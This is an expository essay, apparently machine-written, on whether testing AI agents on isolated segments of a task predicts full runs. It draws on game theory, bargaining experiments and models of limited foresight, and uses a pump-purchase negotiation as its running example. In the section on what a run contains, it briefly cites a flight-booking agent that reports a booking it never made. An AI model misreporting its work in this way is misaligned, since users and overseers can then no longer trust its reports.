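# Whether tests on parts of a task predict how AI agents behave in the whole

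## Segment tests, full runs and what links them

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that works through a task by taking one action after another. Companies use agents to repair software, do research and handle correspondence, and some of these tasks last for hours. A full run is one attempt at a task from its natural start to its end. A segment test runs the agent on one part of the task in isolation. Developers and researchers use segment tests because full runs are slow, expensive and hard to score, and they often draw conclusions about the whole task from the part. These conclusions are sometimes right. An agent that bargains well when a tester starts it in the last phase of a negotiation may bargain just as well when it reaches that phase by itself, but it may also get there having spent its budget and made a promise it cannot keep.

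### What a run contains

A language model takes in text and produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in software, called a harness or scaffold, that carries out the model's commands, returns the results, keeps notes and retries failed steps. Papers differ on whether the harness is part of the agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, uses "agent" for the model and its prompting and treats the harness as separate. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on how to test agents over long tasks, counts the model, prompt, tools, memory and execution framework all as parts of the deployed agent.

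The broader sense suits the question here, because a change to any of these parts can change what the agent does. In this sense, a segment test that runs the same model with different tools or a different memory tests a different agent. The AI company Anthropic gives an example in its developer guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research, and then 95% after staff fixed faulty grading and tasks and switched to a less restrictive scaffold. Anthropic does not say how much of the gain came from the scaffold, so the case is only a warning that such changes may matter.

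Suppose a manufacturer asks its AI agent to buy 1,000 pumps for at most $50,000. The agent negotiates with a supplier by e-mail in three phases. They settle the specification in phase one, the price in phase two, and the delivery date and the penalty for late delivery in phase three. The agent can search a price database and keep notes.

The state of the negotiation at any moment is everything in the environment that later steps depend on, such as the agreed specification, the current offer, the money left and the days until the deadline. The history is the record of earlier steps that the agent can see, here the e-mails, the database results and its own notes. The same state can have different histories. For example, a price of $45 a pump may follow a friendly exchange or three rounds of threats, and the draft contract looks the same either way. A harness that condenses old e-mails into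 a summary also changes the history but not the state.

An action is any step the agent takes, such as sending an offer, searching the database, signing or walking away. The outcome is the state at the end of the run. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked the flight when the database holds no reservation. For the pump buyer, the outcome is the signed contract and its terms, even if the agent reports something different. Because a language model's output involves chance, two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently, so testers repeat the run and report a rate.

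### Four ways to cut a test out of a negotiation

To start an agent partway through a task, a tester needs a checkpoint, which is a declared starting point. Peng and colleagues say a checkpoint consists of the state of the environment, the history the agent sees, the information the tester reveals and the budget for that stage. Changing any of these changes what the test measures.

One way to test the price phase is from a clean start, where someone other than the agent has completed the earlier stages correctly. The tester writes a sound specification, puts it in the file and lets the agent begin with the price. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of linked software bugs, does this in one of its settings. Before the agent tackles each bug, the benchmark resets the code and applies the original developers' fixes for all the earlier bugs, so the agent never builds on its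 own repairs. The tester also has to choose how much of phase one the pump buyer sees, because starting with an empty inbox is a different test from starting with a full one, even when the specification is the same.

The tester can instead replay the phase from a recorded transcript. She takes a real negotiation, restores the state it had when the price talks began, shows the agent the messages up to that point and lets it continue, as many times as she likes. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes a tool that does this for language models playing the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate freely before they move. The paper reports that researchers replayed a single phase of a game between 30 and 120 times to test prompts and persuasive ability. Replay preserves the messy details of real runs. If the transcript comes from another agent, though, it contains e-mails under the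 tested agent's name that the tested agent might never have sent.

A single question about one decision takes even less work to run. The tester describes the position in a paragraph (the supplier wants $46, the limit is $50,000, the deadline is Friday) and asks the agent whether to accept, make a counter-offer or walk away. The agent uses no tools and doesn't face the consequences of its answer. It also learns from the question that it has a decision to make, which it would have to notice by itself in a full run.

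The last way to cut the task is to keep the beginning and drop the end. The test stops once the agent has negotiated the specification, and an estimate of what the final contract would be worth under that specification replaces the rest. Developers already do something similar when they train agents. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, cites work on predicting the reward of a coding run early, which improved training and made the runs cheaper. In a test, it matters whether the agent knows the score in advance, because an agent that is told what each specification will be worth no longer has to foresee the price talks.

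### Why testers do not simply run the whole task

The first consideration is cost. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), the predecessor of that benchmark, an average run used 9.8 million tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure language model usage), cost $10.8 and took 88.9 minutes. One such run is affordable, but a comparison needs many. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, a benchmark in which agents extend a code base over a long series of tasks, put the cost of one full evaluation with a leading model at about $500. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, cites a bill of roughly $40,000 for a public leaderboard covering nine benchmarks, with only one run for each combination of model and scaffold. The phase replays in *Democratizing Diplomacy* used about one eightieth of the tokens that the same number of full games would have used.

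Long runs are also hard to score. The strongest model in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* passed 28.3% of the tasks and the average model 6.4%, so pass/fail scoring would mark nearly every run as a failure. It would not distinguish a pump negotiation that collapses over the delivery date from one in which the agent never answered the first e-mail. Partial credit helps, and it doesn't require a segment test, because the benchmark grades subtasks within a full run. Where this is feasible, a tester can learn about the parts without assuming anything about how they connect.

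Partial credit doesn't help testers observe rare situations. If one supplier in 200 offers the agent a bribe, a tester needs an average of 200 full runs to see one case. Starting from a checkpoint presents the agent with the bribe every time. Peng and colleagues point out that late stages have a milder version of the same problem, because only runs that get through the early stages provide data about them.

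### Three things to predict

Someone who asks whether a segment test "predicts" the full run may have any of three things in mind.

One measure is the success rate of full runs, which is the share of negotiations in which the agent signs an acceptable contract within the limit. A manufacturer that plans to let the agent sign alone needs this number. The usual shortcut is to estimate it by multiplying the success rates of the separate stages (the product baseline), which requires additional assumptions.

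Another is the agent's choices, such as whether it opens low, reveals its limit or takes the bribe. Safety testers mostly care about these, and a test can predict the success rate correctly but get the choices wrong. The pump buyer might sign acceptable contracts in 70% of cases both in the test and in full runs, but hold out on price in the test and, in full runs, give way on price in return for better delivery terms. An agent may also respond to a $46 offer the same way in both settings but fail more often in full runs, because by then it has agreed to a specification that no supplier can meet at that price.

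The third is the ranking of agents. A buyer who has to pick one of two products needs to know only which is better.

Segment tests can predict how agents rank in full runs even when they do not predict success rates. Jin and colleagues found that agents fixed 58.9% of bugs from clean starts and 36.5% when they worked on top of their own earlier repairs, averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the history. The clean-start rate would therefore have been a poor forecast. With the simplest way of managing the history, however, GPT-5.5 came first under both conditions (69.1% and 49.0%) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came last (42.8% and 29.6%). The order in the middle changed, with Claude Opus 4.7 falling from third to fifth. Three models there had been within a percentage point of one another on clean starts, so their original order meant little.

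In the same experiment, the agents solved every bug in 20.0% of the chains when working from clean starts and in 17.0% when working continuously. Clean-start tests would therefore have predicted the rate of complete success to within 3 points, though they would have missed the rate per bug by more than 22 points.

Ndzomga found a similar split when predicting an agent's result on a whole benchmark from a selection of its tasks. With the best selection methods, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, where 1 means the same order. Predictions of the scores themselves got much worse when the agents differed from those used to select the tasks, and the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explained fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.54. The selections contained complete tasks rather than parts of one task, so the result supports segment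 tests only indirectly.

Models can also rank differently on short tasks than in long projects. In the continuous setting of *SWE-Milestone*, GPT 5.2 scored 23.30%, while GPT 5.2-Codex, its coding version, scored 13.46%. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that tuning a model for isolated coding tasks need not help it in long projects. One pair of models is weak evidence for a general claim, but such a reversal would mislead someone who chose an agent on short tasks alone.

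### Game trees and reasoning from the end

Game theory has an exact vocabulary for parts and wholes. A game tree is a diagram in which every point is a decision by one player, every branch is a possible move, and every end point lists what each player gets. Take a small piece of the pump negotiation. The manufacturer's agent insists on $42 a pump or settles for $45, and the supplier then delivers on time or late. At $45 the supplier would like a repeat order, which it can win only by being punctual. At $42 it does not care. Suppose the gains, in thousands of dollars, are these:

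| Price | Delivery | Manufacturer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $42 | on time | 13 | 1 |
| $42 | late | 5 | 4 |
| $45 | on time | 10 | 9 |
| $45 | late | 2 | 7 |

Backward induction solves the game from its last move. At $42 the supplier does better by delivering late (4 against 1), which leaves the manufacturer with 5. At $45 the supplier does better by delivering on time (9 against 7), which leaves the manufacturer with 10. The agent should therefore settle for $45. An agent that considers only the price will insist on $42 and get 5 instead of 10.

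A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at one decision point, contains everything that can follow from it, and is a complete game by itself. The supplier's choice after $42 is a subgame, and so is its choice after $45. Players are in a subgame-perfect equilibrium when no player could gain by changing only their own plan in any subgame, including those they never reach. This rules out empty threats. The supplier may threaten to deliver late if it is paid $45 instead of $48, but delivering late would cost it 2, so the agent can ignore the threat.

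Splitting the game into parts doesn't change how players who reason this way behave. They play a subgame the same way however they reached it, and a tester can replace the delivery phase with its values, 5 and 10, without changing the price chosen. Economists call the first property subgame consistency and the second truncation consistency, and have tested both on people.

Many real segments are not strictly subgames. A subgame must start where the player about to move knows the exact position in the game tree, and it must not separate positions that a player cannot tell apart. The price phase fails this condition if the manufacturer does not know the supplier's costs. The phase-one e-mails then contain evidence about those costs, perhaps in how readily the supplier agreed to a better seal. A clean start without those e-mails removes information that even a perfectly rational manufacturer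 would use.

### The assumption behind every segment test

A tester who uses part of a task to predict how an agent will behave in the whole has to assume that the agent's behaviour at a given point depends only on what the test reproduces there. For a language model, one version of this assumption is almost guaranteed by design, because a model with fixed weights and settings computes the odds of its next words from its input. A replay that restores every message, note and tool result should therefore give the next action the same odds as in the original run. For the test to predict what happens after that action, the supplier and the rest of the environment must also respond as they would have in the original run.

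Few segment tests recreate all the conditions of the full run. The tester may leave out the agent's notes, tell the agent that its task is now to settle the price, or allow as many steps for one phase as the agent would have had for all three. She may also tell the agent that the test ends with the price, which removes its reason to preserve goodwill for the delivery talks. These differences are harmless if the agent would have acted the same way without them, but testers have to check that for each agent.

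Even when the assumption holds, it covers only half of a forecast. The share of full runs in which the agent makes some choice in the price phase is a sum over all the points at which that phase can begin:

share of runs with the choice = sum over starting points of (share of runs that reach the point × chance of the choice from there)

A segment test estimates how likely an agent is to make the choice from starting points the tester picked. In full runs, how often the agent reaches each point depends on its own conduct in phase one, which a clean start replaces with someone else's. Peng and colleagues describe this problem in software, where an agent may solve an early stage in a valid way that does not fit the next stage's checkpoint, which was built from the reference solution. Similarly, if an agent buying pumps always persuades the supplier to provide fewer, better pumps, it will never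 face the price negotiations the tester prepared, however accurately she measured its conduct in them.

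## People who play a subgame differently inside the full game

Economists have long studied whether people who bargain reason back from the end. The simplest setting is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, both get nothing. A responder who wants only money accepts any positive amount, so by backward induction the proposer should offer the smallest positive amount. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran the game in 1982. Samuelson reports in *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics* (2005) that they and many later researchers found instead that proposers typically offer an even split, and that those who ask for two-thirds or more have a good chance of being rejected.

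People may not reason backwards, or they may do so but want something besides money. A responder who dislikes ending up far behind the other player will turn down a small offer, and a proposer who foresees this will offer more. Experiments with longer games did not settle which explanation was right. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton reported in 1985 that two-stage bargaining came out much closer to the prediction for selfish players, but Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth reported in 1989 that people did not respond to the cost of delay and the length of the game as the theory predicts. A researcher had to know what the players wanted before treating any of these results as a test of backward induction.

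### Splitting backward induction in two

In *A Backward Induction Experiment*, Binmore, McCarthy and colleagues (2002) had people play one-stage and two-stage bargaining games. In the one-stage game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, each player gets a fixed amount. The ultimatum game is the special case in which both amounts are zero. In the two-stage game, a player who rejects the opening proposal makes a counter-proposal, which the first player accepts or rejects.

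The second stage of the longer game is therefore a one-stage game with the roles swapped. Someone who reasons backwards solves that stage as if it stood alone, then treats the result as the payoff from a rejection in the first stage. Without knowing the players' goals, an experimenter can check subgame consistency by having people play the second stage by itself, and truncation consistency by having them play a one-stage game in which a rejection pays what the second stage would have yielded.

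To test both properties, Binmore and colleagues varied the rejection payoffs in the one-stage games and compared the outcomes with those of the two-stage games. They found systematic violations of both, which random slips that cancel out on average cannot explain.

### Why a taste for fairness is not enough

The result matters because of what it rules out, as a small example with invented numbers illustrates. Anna and Ben have $10 to divide, and Anna proposes first. If Ben rejects her offer, the pot shrinks to $6 and he proposes a split. If Anna rejects that, both get nothing. Assume that each of them accepts an offer when rejecting it would be equally good. If they care only about money, Ben can offer Anna nothing in the second stage and keep all $6, so Anna has to open by offering him $6.

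Now suppose that both hate to be behind. Each values an outcome like this:

value = own money − ½ × (other's money − own money), if the other player gets more

value = own money, otherwise

In the second stage, Ben offers Anna x dollars and keeps 6 − x. Anna values any offer below $3 at x − ½(6 − 2x), which is 2x − 3. A rejection is worth 0 to her, so she accepts $1.50 or more. Ben offers $1.50 and keeps $4.50. In the first stage, Ben values any offer y below $5 at y − ½(10 − 2y), which is 2y − 5. He can get $4.50 by rejecting, so Anna has to offer him $4.75.

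Anna and Ben reasoned backwards without a mistake, but an observer who thinks they are selfish will expect an opening offer of $6, see $4.75, and conclude that they cannot reason backwards. Both consistencies hold. If they play the $6 game by itself, Ben again offers $1.50. If an experimenter removes the second stage and announces that a rejection pays $1.50 to Anna and $4.50 to Ben, Ben faces the same comparison as before and Anna again offers $4.75. Replacing the ½ with another weight would change the offers, but both consistencies would still hold. They would also hold under any other formula in which the value of an outcome depends only on the final amounts.

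Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in 1999, and Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels in 2000, published well-known models of fairness in which a player's satisfaction depends on her own payoff and her opponent's. Samuelson, who helped run the 2002 experiment, concludes from it that preferences must depend on more than the players' payoffs.

That conclusion needs some extra assumptions, including that Anna and Ben know each other's tastes, which real players usually don't. Samuelson calls wide differences between people one of the most robust findings of experimental economics. Suppose that some Annas mind being behind and others don't. An Anna who doesn't mind has less to fear from the second stage, so she can risk a lower opening offer, which Ben is more likely to reject. Annas like her are then overrepresented in the second stage, where they will settle for less than $1.50, and a clever Ben can guess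 from the opening offer that he is probably facing one. Offers and rejections there would differ from those in the stand-alone game even if everyone cared only about final payoffs. Strictly speaking, the second stage is no longer a subgame, because Ben doesn't know Anna's tastes, just as the price phase of the pump negotiation is not a subgame when the manufacturer doesn't know the supplier's costs.

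Truncation has a similar problem. If Anna rejects one counter-offer in five, Ben's second stage is a gamble that pays $4.50 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, or $3.60 on average. If Ben is cautious, he prefers a certain $3.60 to this gamble, and Samuelson notes that people in laboratories avoid risk even when the sums are small. So if the experimenter replaces the second stage with a fixed $3.60, Ben will hold out for more than he would in the two-stage game. To replace the stage exactly, the experimenter has to give Ben the same gamble.

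A gap between two averages therefore refutes payoff-only tastes only if players know each other's tastes and the replacement reproduces the risk. Samuelson also supports his conclusion with an experiment that Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published in 2003, and with several studies in which people rewarded opponents who had treated them well and punished those who had not.

### What might explain the violations

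This last group of studies suggests the most direct explanation, that people care how they came to face a decision. Samuelson describes the pattern as reciprocity, in which a player is more likely to want her opponent to do well if he has been kind or fair.

Suppose Anna resents Ben for rejecting an opening offer she thought was decent, and this doubles her dislike of being behind, from ½ to 1 in her formula. She now values an offer of x at x − (6 − 2x), or 3x − 6, and turns down anything below $2. In the stand-alone game she would have taken $1.50. Her choices differ even though the rules and the pot are the same, so this is a failure of subgame consistency.

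This difference in play can also look like a failure of truncation consistency. If Ben foresees Anna's resentment, he expects to keep $4 in the second stage instead of $4.50, and will accept an opening offer of $4.50. An experimenter who measured the second stage in isolation will set the rejection payoffs at $1.50 and $4.50 and wrongly predict an opening offer of $4.75. An experimenter who measured second stages that people reached through their own play will use $2 and $4 and correctly predict $4.50. Whether truncation works may therefore depend on where the replacement values come from.

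Reciprocity is easy to offer as an explanation after the fact. Samuelson complains that appeals to fairness often have an "I know it when I see it" quality. He thinks researchers will need explicit models, and experiments designed around those models, to separate reciprocity from altruism, trust and a dislike of inequality.

Another explanation is that players are still learning. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) modelled players of the ultimatum game who adjust their behaviour through experience and keep making small errors. A responder who turns down a tiny offer loses very little, so she has little reason to stop doing it. They argue that responders are therefore likely to make more errors than proposers, and that learning then readily leads to outcomes that are not subgame-perfect. A learner might well play a second stage differently than she would play the same game alone, if only because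 she gets less practice at it when most opening offers are accepted. Samuelson raises the objection that it is hard to say what a responder in so simple a game has left to learn.

Random error is a weaker explanation for the violations. Economists often model it by assuming that players choose better options more often than worse ones. Samuelson reports a proof by Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok that such a model can fit any behaviour if it puts no limits on the errors. The model therefore explains the violations only if economists specify beforehand which errors to expect.

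The players may also have understood the game differently from the experimenters. Samuelson argues that people simplify an unfamiliar situation and may keep different details from the ones the experimenter considers important. He also cites the statistician Leonard Savage's view that people break the world into small problems. Someone may act consistently within each problem but not across them, and could easily treat a one-stage game and the second half of a two-stage game as separate problems.

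Short-sightedness can explain only part of the result. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues found in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* that bargainers looked only a limited way ahead. This would make them violate truncation consistency, but it gives them no reason to change how they play a last stage.

### The same two assumptions in tests of AI agents

A tester might start the pump-buying agent at the delivery phase to predict how it will behave there in full runs. This relies on subgame consistency, which means the agent treats the supplier the same way whether it argued over the price for two days or received the agreed price in a file. A tester might also stop the negotiation once the parties agree on a price and fill in an estimate of what the delivery terms will be worth. This relies on truncation consistency, which means the agent chooses the same price as it would with the delivery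 talks still ahead.

An agent can have one property without the other, so a tester needs to check whichever one she relies on. If she splits the negotiation in two, scores the first half with an estimate and runs the second half alone, she needs the agent to have both. The example of Anna's resentment also applies to the tester's estimate. If she gets that estimate by running the delivery phase in isolation, any error in that test carries over into the score for the first half.

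Binmore and colleagues studied people, so their results do not show that a language model will deviate in the same direction, or at all. Their design is easier to transfer to AI agents because it doesn't require the experimenter to know the player's preferences, which even an agent's developers may not know.

### Choices in advance and choices in play

Other experiments give more encouraging results for partial tests. Many economists collect decisions with the strategy method. Each player states in advance what she would do at every point where she might have to move, and the experimenter then carries out the choice that applies. The alternative is direct response, in which she decides after seeing what the other player does.

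The strategy method is attractive for the same reason as testing an AI agent from a checkpoint, which is that rare situations come up every time. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, give the example of a game in which the first player could take a safe payoff or pass the decision to the second. Only five of the 66 first movers passed, so direct response would have produced five observations of what second players do, while the strategy method produced 66.

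Brandts and Charness collected every experiment they could find that compared the two methods. Of the 29 comparisons, 16 found no difference, nine had mixed results and four found a clear difference. Those that found no difference include versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a public-goods game, auctions, gifts to people who had lost a lottery, and several trust games, in which one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return.

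All four clear differences came from games in which players could punish, trust or cooperate with each other. In a 2003 experiment, Brandts and Charness found that players punished someone who had made an unfavourable move about twice as often in live play as when they chose in advance. Jeannette Brosig and colleagues, also in 2003, found that nobody who chose in advance punished a selfish move, even when punishing cost little, while 42% did so when they had just seen the move. Marco Casari and Timothy Cason reported in 2009 that players in a trust game returned more money in live play. In the fourth game, whose payoff grew until someone stopped it, people cooperated more in live play.

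Averages can hide differences between what people choose in advance and what they do in live play. In an ultimatum game experiment by Robert Oxoby and Kendra McLeish, which Brandts and Charness list among the mixed results, responders accepted offers at nearly the same rate when they chose in advance (81.5%) as in live play (76.7%). But when the offer was only 2 out of 10, 39% said in advance that they would accept it, and nobody accepted it in live play.

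| What the experimenters measured | Chosen in advance | Live play |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing an unfavourable move after a deceptive message | 28% | 56% |
| Punishing an unfavourable move after an honest message | 12% | 27% |
| Punishing a selfish move at low cost | 0% | 42% |
| Average amount returned in a trust game | 7.4 | 12.6 |
| Accepting an ultimatum offer of 2 out of 10 | 39% | 0% |

Brandts and Charness found five studies with data on punishment or rejection, and in all five the rate or level was higher in live play. If live play made no difference, all five would come out higher by chance once in 32 times. They had expected emotion in general to matter, but could not confirm it. Of the 22 comparisons they thought involved emotions, 12 showed no difference.

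The number of situations players must plan for may matter too. All four clear differences came from the 13 comparisons in which players had to plan for at most two situations, and none came from the 16 with more. Experience may also reduce the gap, since three of the four differences came from games that people played only once. Brandts and Charness treat both patterns cautiously because there are few studies.

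The 16 null results don't prove that the methods agree. A study with few subjects can easily miss a real difference. In one trust game, 8 of 19 responders cooperated in live play and 5 of 19 cooperated when they chose in advance, a large gap but not a statistically significant one. Several other studies asked people for a plan and then let them revise it once they knew the situation. In one, only two of 63 people changed anything, but Brandts and Charness point out that people may not like to change their minds.

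Averages can also match when individual behavior differs. Darryl Seale and Amnon Rapoport studied a game in which players decide whether to enter a market of limited size. The average number of entrants hardly depended on the method, but individual players followed different rules for when to enter. A test with this result could be used to forecast a total, but not to learn how a particular agent decides.

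The strategy method did better at detecting what changes people's behaviour. In Brandts and Charness's punishment experiment, deception roughly doubled the rate of punishment under both methods, although the rates themselves were far apart. Brandts and Charness know of no case in which an effect appeared with advance choices but not in live play. However, Güth and colleagues found an effect in 2001 that appeared only in live play, where responders were slightly more or less forgiving depending on which other splits the proposer could have chosen. If the pattern holds, an effect found with advance choices probably also occurs in live play, but failing to find one is weak evidence that live play has none.

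These results are consistent with the experiment of Binmore and colleagues, because choosing in advance changes less than playing a subgame on its own. Someone who chooses in advance still knows the whole game, and her choice still counts if play reaches that point, so she misses only the experience of getting there. Players of a stand-alone subgame have no earlier stage at all. The differences that remain when people choose in advance mostly concern punishment, as one would expect if people respond to how they have just been treated.

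Later work has weakened the case for the strategy method. *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method I* names further studies in which the strategy method and live play led to different conclusions. It also gives a condition under which the two are strategically equivalent, which is that their payoffs match at corresponding end points, apart from a change of scale and an added constant. Monetary payoffs usually meet this condition, but players' satisfaction may not. Chen and Schonger, in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*, note that a decision at one point in a game can affect how a player feels about the outcome at another. For instance, a woman who has to write down in advance that she would punish a selfish partner may feel petty when he turns out to be generous. In live play, she would not have had to decide whether to punish him. They find experimentally that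 ignoring such effects can lead to significant differences in what people decide.

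## Models of players who look only a few moves ahead

At the start of a game, a chess player looks only a few moves ahead because she can't reason back from checkmate. She judges the positions she could reach, makes the move that leads to the best one, and repeats the process after her opponent replies. Economists have modeled bargaining and other games that unfold in stages this way. These models matter for segment tests because a player with short foresight can play the end of a game perfectly but the beginning badly, and a test that starts near the end will miss her mistakes.

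### Solving a shortened game

Mantovani (2012), in *Essays in Forward Looking Behavior in Strategic Interactions*, calls the procedure limited backward induction. The player cuts the game off after the last stage she can see and assigns a value to each point where her view ends. She solves this shortened game by backward induction, treating those values as payoffs, and makes the first move of her solution. At her next turn she sees further into the game and replaces her old solution with a new one, so her moves need not form a consistent plan.

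Suppose the pump-buying agent that insisted on $42 looks no further than the price and values each price at the average of its possible payoffs. At $42 it could gain $13,000 or $5,000, depending on the delivery, which averages $9,000. At $45 it could gain $10,000 or $2,000, which averages $6,000, so it insists on $42. If it looked one stage further, it would settle for $45, the choice backward induction gives.

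Mantovani does not specify how players value the last positions they can foresee. They might use the average, best or worst of the payoffs that could follow. The short-sighted pump buyer chooses $42 under any of these rules, but in other games the choice depends on the rule.

In Mantovani's model, players look further ahead when the stakes are higher and less far ahead when there are more possible continuations. A segment usually has fewer continuations than the whole task, so a test on a segment may overstate how far ahead people look in the whole task.

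How the game is presented may matter too. Mantovani and Paolo Crosetto tested this with the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue while the money at stake grows. Stopping pays a player more than letting the opponent stop next, so by backward induction the first player should stop at once, but people usually continue for a while. Players who had to work out the later payoffs themselves stopped later than those who saw all the payoffs in a game tree. Cox and James had made a similar change to a more competitive version of the game and found the opposite.

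Mantovani considers Philippe Jehiel's 1995 model probably the first of this type. In Jehiel's model, players take turns in a game that repeats without end. Each player correctly forecasts a limited number of coming moves and picks the action with the highest average payoff over that stretch, ignoring everything after it. Because the forecasts are correct, the model suits players who have had time to learn. Mantovani's model suits people playing a game for the first time, who often forecast wrongly. Each player acts as if the next player sees one stage less than she does, the one after that two stages less, and so on down to a player who sees only his own move. She treats her own later turns the same way, so she underestimates how much she will understand when she reaches them.

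Short foresight isn't always a handicap. In 2001 Jehiel studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains in any one round by betraying the other. He treated payoffs beyond the players' view as random. He found that if such players give the future a middling weight, they can cooperate throughout, and constant betrayal is not an equilibrium. Ewerhart and Winter, in *Limited Backward Induction as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, prove that limited backward induction can be rational for someone who is certain of the game tree only up to a horizon, given suitable values for the positions there. They also show that a longer horizon helps a player in strictly competitive games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but not in every game.

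### Three rounds of bargaining

Johnson and colleagues used a game short enough to solve by hand. Anna offers Ben part of $5.00. If he refuses, the sum shrinks to $2.50 and he makes her an offer. If she refuses, it shrinks to $1.25 and she makes the last offer. If he refuses that, both get nothing.

Suppose Anna and Ben care only about money and accept an offer when refusing would be equally good. In round three Anna offers nothing and keeps $1.25. In round two Ben must therefore offer her $1.25, which leaves $1.25 for him. In round one Anna must offer him $1.25, and she keeps $3.75.

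Suppose Anna treats the last round she can see as final. If she sees only round one, she thinks Ben has to take whatever she offers, so she offers $0. If she also sees round two, she expects Ben to keep the whole $2.50 in that round, so she offers him $2.50 in round one. She offers $1.25 only if she sees all three rounds.

| Later rounds the proposer can see | Offer in round one | Offer if the game starts in round two | Offer if the game starts in round three |
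|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| One | $2.50 | $1.25 | $0 |
| Two | $1.25 | $1.25 | $0 |

A tester who starts the game in round two and lets Anna make the offer cannot tell whether she looks one round ahead or two. She offers $1.25 in both cases, because only one round remains after that. In the full game, she offers $2.50 if she looks one round ahead and $1.25 if she looks two rounds ahead. If she looks only one round ahead, she still satisfies subgame consistency, so the test correctly predicts what she does in round two of the full game. But she violates truncation consistency, as did the people in Binmore and colleagues' experiment. If the tester removes the later rounds and announces that a refusal pays each player $1.25, she offers $1.25 instead of $2.50.

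The size of the offer is a poor guide to foresight in this game. As Anna's foresight grows, her offer rises from nothing to half the money and then falls to a quarter. With a foresight of one round, she splits the money evenly, and an onlooker might think she is fair-minded.

The offer also depends on how she values the rounds she cannot see. Mantovani supposes that a player who sees only as far as round two assumes each side would get half of the remaining $1.25, or 62.5 cents, after a refusal in that round. The player then expects Ben to offer her 62.5 cents in round two and keep about $1.87, so she offers him that amount in round one, instead of the $2.50 she would offer if she treated round two as final.

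### What the bargainers offered and what they looked at

In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, participants offered other people $2.11 on average. They offered $1.84 to computer players that they knew would play the subgame-perfect strategy. After a lesson in backward induction, they offered the computer players $1.22, close to the predicted $1.25.

The offers to robots count against fairness as the main explanation. Few people mind being unfair to a computer program, so people who cared about fairness and reasoned backwards should have offered the robots $1.25. The average offer fell by 27 cents, from $2.11 to $1.84, when robots replaced people, and by another 62 cents, to $1.22, after the lesson. Johnson and colleagues conclude that limited computation explains most of the departure from the prediction and fairness explains some.

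Fairness may not account for all of the 27 cents. People sometimes refuse good offers out of spite or confusion, which a robot never does. Mantovani reports that people refused half of the offers below $2 in this experiment, so even a selfish Anna who planned perfectly would have good reason to offer a person more than $1.25.

Johnson and colleagues also recorded what the players looked at. The screen hid the size of each round's pie until the player opened it, and the computer logged the order in which players opened the pies and how long they looked at each. The same group had introduced this method in *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses*. Someone who reasons backwards needs to know the last pie first. Players who had not had the lesson did not look at the pies in the order backward induction requires, or for as long. This evidence is valuable because it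 doesn't depend on the players' tastes, since a fair-minded planner needs to know the last pie as much as a selfish one does. But it is indirect, because a player could read the three numbers from first to last, remember them, and then reason backwards in her head.

The average offers are weaker evidence of how far individuals looked ahead. Mantovani's figure of $1.87 is close to the $1.84 that people offered robots, and he calls the match perfect. But the average would also be about $1.87 if half the players saw one round ahead and offered $2.50, while the other half saw the whole game and offered $1.25. Telling these two accounts apart would require the individual offers.

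The lesson's effect suggests that most people could reason backwards in this game but did not think to do so. They may also have learned from the lesson which offer the experimenters considered correct. When people who had learned backward induction bargained with people who had not, Johnson and colleagues found that offers ended up about halfway between the predicted amount and $2.11.

### A race with a small prize on the way

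Mantovani wanted a game in which tastes for fairness could not affect play. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 6 to a running total, which starts at 1. Whoever reaches 66 wins 100 points, and the other gets nothing. A player who lands on 59 can always win, because the opponent's next move must leave the total within 6 of 66. Landing on 52 secures 59, landing on 45 secures 52, and so on down to 3. The first player can therefore always win by adding 2 and then landing on every seventh number after 3.

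In an earlier experiment with shorter races, Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov (2010, *Experience and insight in the Race game*) found that people discover these key numbers one by one, starting with the one nearest the end. This could be because people work back a few steps from the final target before giving up, or because they look a few steps ahead from wherever they are.

To tell these apart, Mantovani added a prize of 30 points for reaching 40 in half of the sessions. The key numbers for this prize are 5, 12, 19, 26 and 33. The prize is a trap, because a player who lands on 40 lets the opponent add 5 and reach 45, a key number for the 100 points. A player who reasons back from 66 finds the path to the large prize first, while one who looks ahead from the current total first finds the path to the small prize, because 40 is closer.

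A player who had solved the whole race might still go for 40 first, hoping to win both prizes against a weak opponent. So Mantovani let players privately claim, at any time, that they were going to win a prize. A correct claim earned more the earlier it was made, and a wrong one brought a fine. He shows that a risk-neutral player who has solved the race before the total reaches 37 should never claim the small prize and delay claiming the large one, whatever they believe about the opponent.

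The 96 participants played eight races each. In their first four races, about 80% of those who could have landed on an early key number for the 100 points failed to do so, compared with 83% for someone choosing at random. When the trap was present, most players stopped making errors on the path to 40 before they did on the path to 66, and they claimed the small prize earlier. Their thinking times fit the same account. Without the trap, players took about 10 seconds per move until the total reached 40, up to 30 seconds around 50, and about 10 seconds again by 60. The trap added a similar peak between 20 and 40. Someone who planned the whole race would have done the hard thinking at the start.

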